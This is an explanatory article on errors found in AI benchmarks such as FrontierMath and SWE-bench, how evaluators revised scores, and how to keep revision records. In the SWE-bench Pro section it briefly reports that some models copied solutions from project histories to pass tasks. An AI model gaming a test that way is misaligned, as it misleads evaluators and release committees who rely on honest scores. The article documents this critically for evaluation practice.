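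FrontierMath v2 corrected errors in the benchmark, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Epoch handled the change well by warning readers a month ahead, changing the version number, reporting the number of changes and linking to the old version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, and that Epoch calculated new scores for selected notable models.

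A sampling interval doesn't account for wrong answer keys. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier. If a model can solve 70% of the 50 problems, but every faulty problem counts as a failure, it will score about 22 out of 50. The Wilson interval for that score is 31% to 58%, which excludes 70%. This is a worst case, since some errors would not have affected the grade.

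Epoch had also recorded smaller fixes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that after correcting the wording of one problem, Epoch retested every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. It named the two models that solved the reworded problem, adjusted the scores and changed the version number to 1.1.4. Retesting only the stronger models saves money but slightly favours them, because the others could not gain a point.

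### OpenAI's two withdrawals

SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software bugs, using hidden tests to check their code. OpenAI published this set of 500 problems in 2024, after experts had checked them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, 16% of the whole set. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, evidently because they had seen them in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

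An audit of failures mostly finds errors that made the score too low. Similarly, rechecking only the answers marked harmful can only reduce a harm rate.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents with a human reviewer judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers counted 249. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, with a sampling margin of about ±3 points. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass and others were too strict, so nobody can tell from the total whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

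OpenAI withdrew its support for the two tests, but neither notice gives corrected scores for earlier models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. That person told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Publishers should give readers an address for reporting errors, and answer the reports.

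These were coding tests, but OpenAI writes that flawed evaluations can also misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough. It says its test results inform its release decisions. Neither notice says whether any earlier decision relied on the faulty scores.

### Using past revisions to estimate the total error

An evaluator can use the size of past corrections to estimate how far the next one might move a score. If R is their typical size (the root mean square) and they are unrelated to sampling error, the typical total error is

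√(SE² + R²)

For the chatbot with 12 harmful answers to 400 prompts, the clustered standard error is 1.43 points. If earlier corrections to the same test typically moved scores by 2 points (R = 2), the combined standard error is 2.46 points, and the margin of error grows from ±2.8 to ±4.8 points. Changes of method don't belong in R, because they change what the score measures.

This calculation is rough because most evaluators have made only a few corrections, and R can't include errors that nobody has found. If nearly all the corrections went in one direction, the current score probably needs correcting in that direction too, and a symmetrical margin would be misleading. It is therefore better to print the sampling interval as usual and add a sentence such as "Past corrections have typically moved scores on this test by 2 points."

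An evaluator with no past corrections shouldn't set R to zero. Epoch cautiously estimated 10% but eventually had to fix more than four times that share, which it learned only by reviewing the problems.

### What a revision record contains

A revision record lets readers trace each change and see whether it matters to them. The fictitious entry below is for the same chatbot. The developer had promised a harm rate below 8% and released the model because the upper end of the confidence interval was 7.3%.

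| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | 1.1, 20 October 2026; replaces 1.0 of 7 September |
| Type of change | Correction of an error |
| Old value | 12/400 (3%; 95% interval 1.2% to 7.3%) |
| New value | 22/400 (5.5%; 95% interval 2.8% to 10.5%) |
| Reason | The graders' software hid text inside code blocks. Both graders reread all 400 answers and found 10 more harmful ones. |
| Effect on conclusions | The result no longer shows that the harm rate is below 8%. |
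| Other scores affected | The previous model's score, from the same software; new grades due 3 November |
| Who was told | The developer's release committee and the outside evaluator, 16 October; customers, 20 October |

The evaluator should announce the correction even though the new score lies inside the old interval, because the correction overturns the conclusion. The evaluator must tell the release committee first, so that the committee can restrict the model while the evaluator prepares the public notice. If the evaluator withdrew the score instead, the committee should treat the harm rate as undetermined rather than keep relying on 3%.

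Minor changes need only a line in the record, but that line is useful because readers notice unexplained differences. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, points out that ARC Prize's article listed o3's score as 2.9% while its leaderboard showed 3.0%. The difference may be due to rounding, a new run or a correction.

### How statistical agencies revise their figures

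The European Statistics Code of Practice tells statistical offices to give advance notice of major revisions and changes of method, to correct errors as early as possible and publicise them, and to analyse their revisions regularly. Epoch's warning in May served as advance notice. METR publicised its correction on the day but did not give its size until later.

Statistical agencies revise published figures on a schedule. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three successive estimates of each quarter's GDP, followed by annual updates, and it reports how large its past revisions have been. Evaluators can't schedule when they will find errors, but they could change their methods only on fixed dates, so that readers know when new scores will stop being comparable with earlier ones.

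When an agency changes its method, it often recalculates earlier years. An evaluator can do the same without rerunning the models if only the grading or analysis has changed and the models' answers are still on file. If the prompts have changed, the old models must answer them again, which is impossible once the developer has retired them. In that case, the evaluator can compare old and new models on only the unchanged items. FrontierMath has 203 unchanged items, though they may be easier or harder than the ones Epoch had to fix.

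Most revisions to official figures incorporate late data, and users expect these revisions. The corrections described here fixed mistakes, and a developer may have released a model because of the uncorrected score. A statistical agency's revision policy is a good guide for recording the dates and values of changes, but an AI evaluator has more reason than the agency to record who relied on the old score.

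### Do visible corrections punish careful evaluators?

An evaluator might object that a public list of mistakes makes a careful organisation look worse than one that never checks its work. Even routine revisions carry this risk. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a jobs report cut the figures for the previous two months by 258,000.

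Evaluators should record their checks as well as their corrections, including checks that found nothing, such as "Reread 100 random answers on 5 November; no changes." A blank record then suggests that no one has checked the score. Keeping this record is better than hiding corrections, which would protect the evaluator but leave people using the wrong score. Regulators and customers can help by requiring a record from every evaluator, so that careful evaluators aren't the only ones with visible mistakes.

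Evaluators can also present a correction as part of their work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists its "modelling error correction" alongside its research on the limits of time horizons. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch described FrontierMath's original error rate as comparable to those of other major machine-learning benchmarks, such as ImageNet. If the comparison is fair, it should worry anyone who relies on an unaudited test, because that test may contain a similar share of errors.
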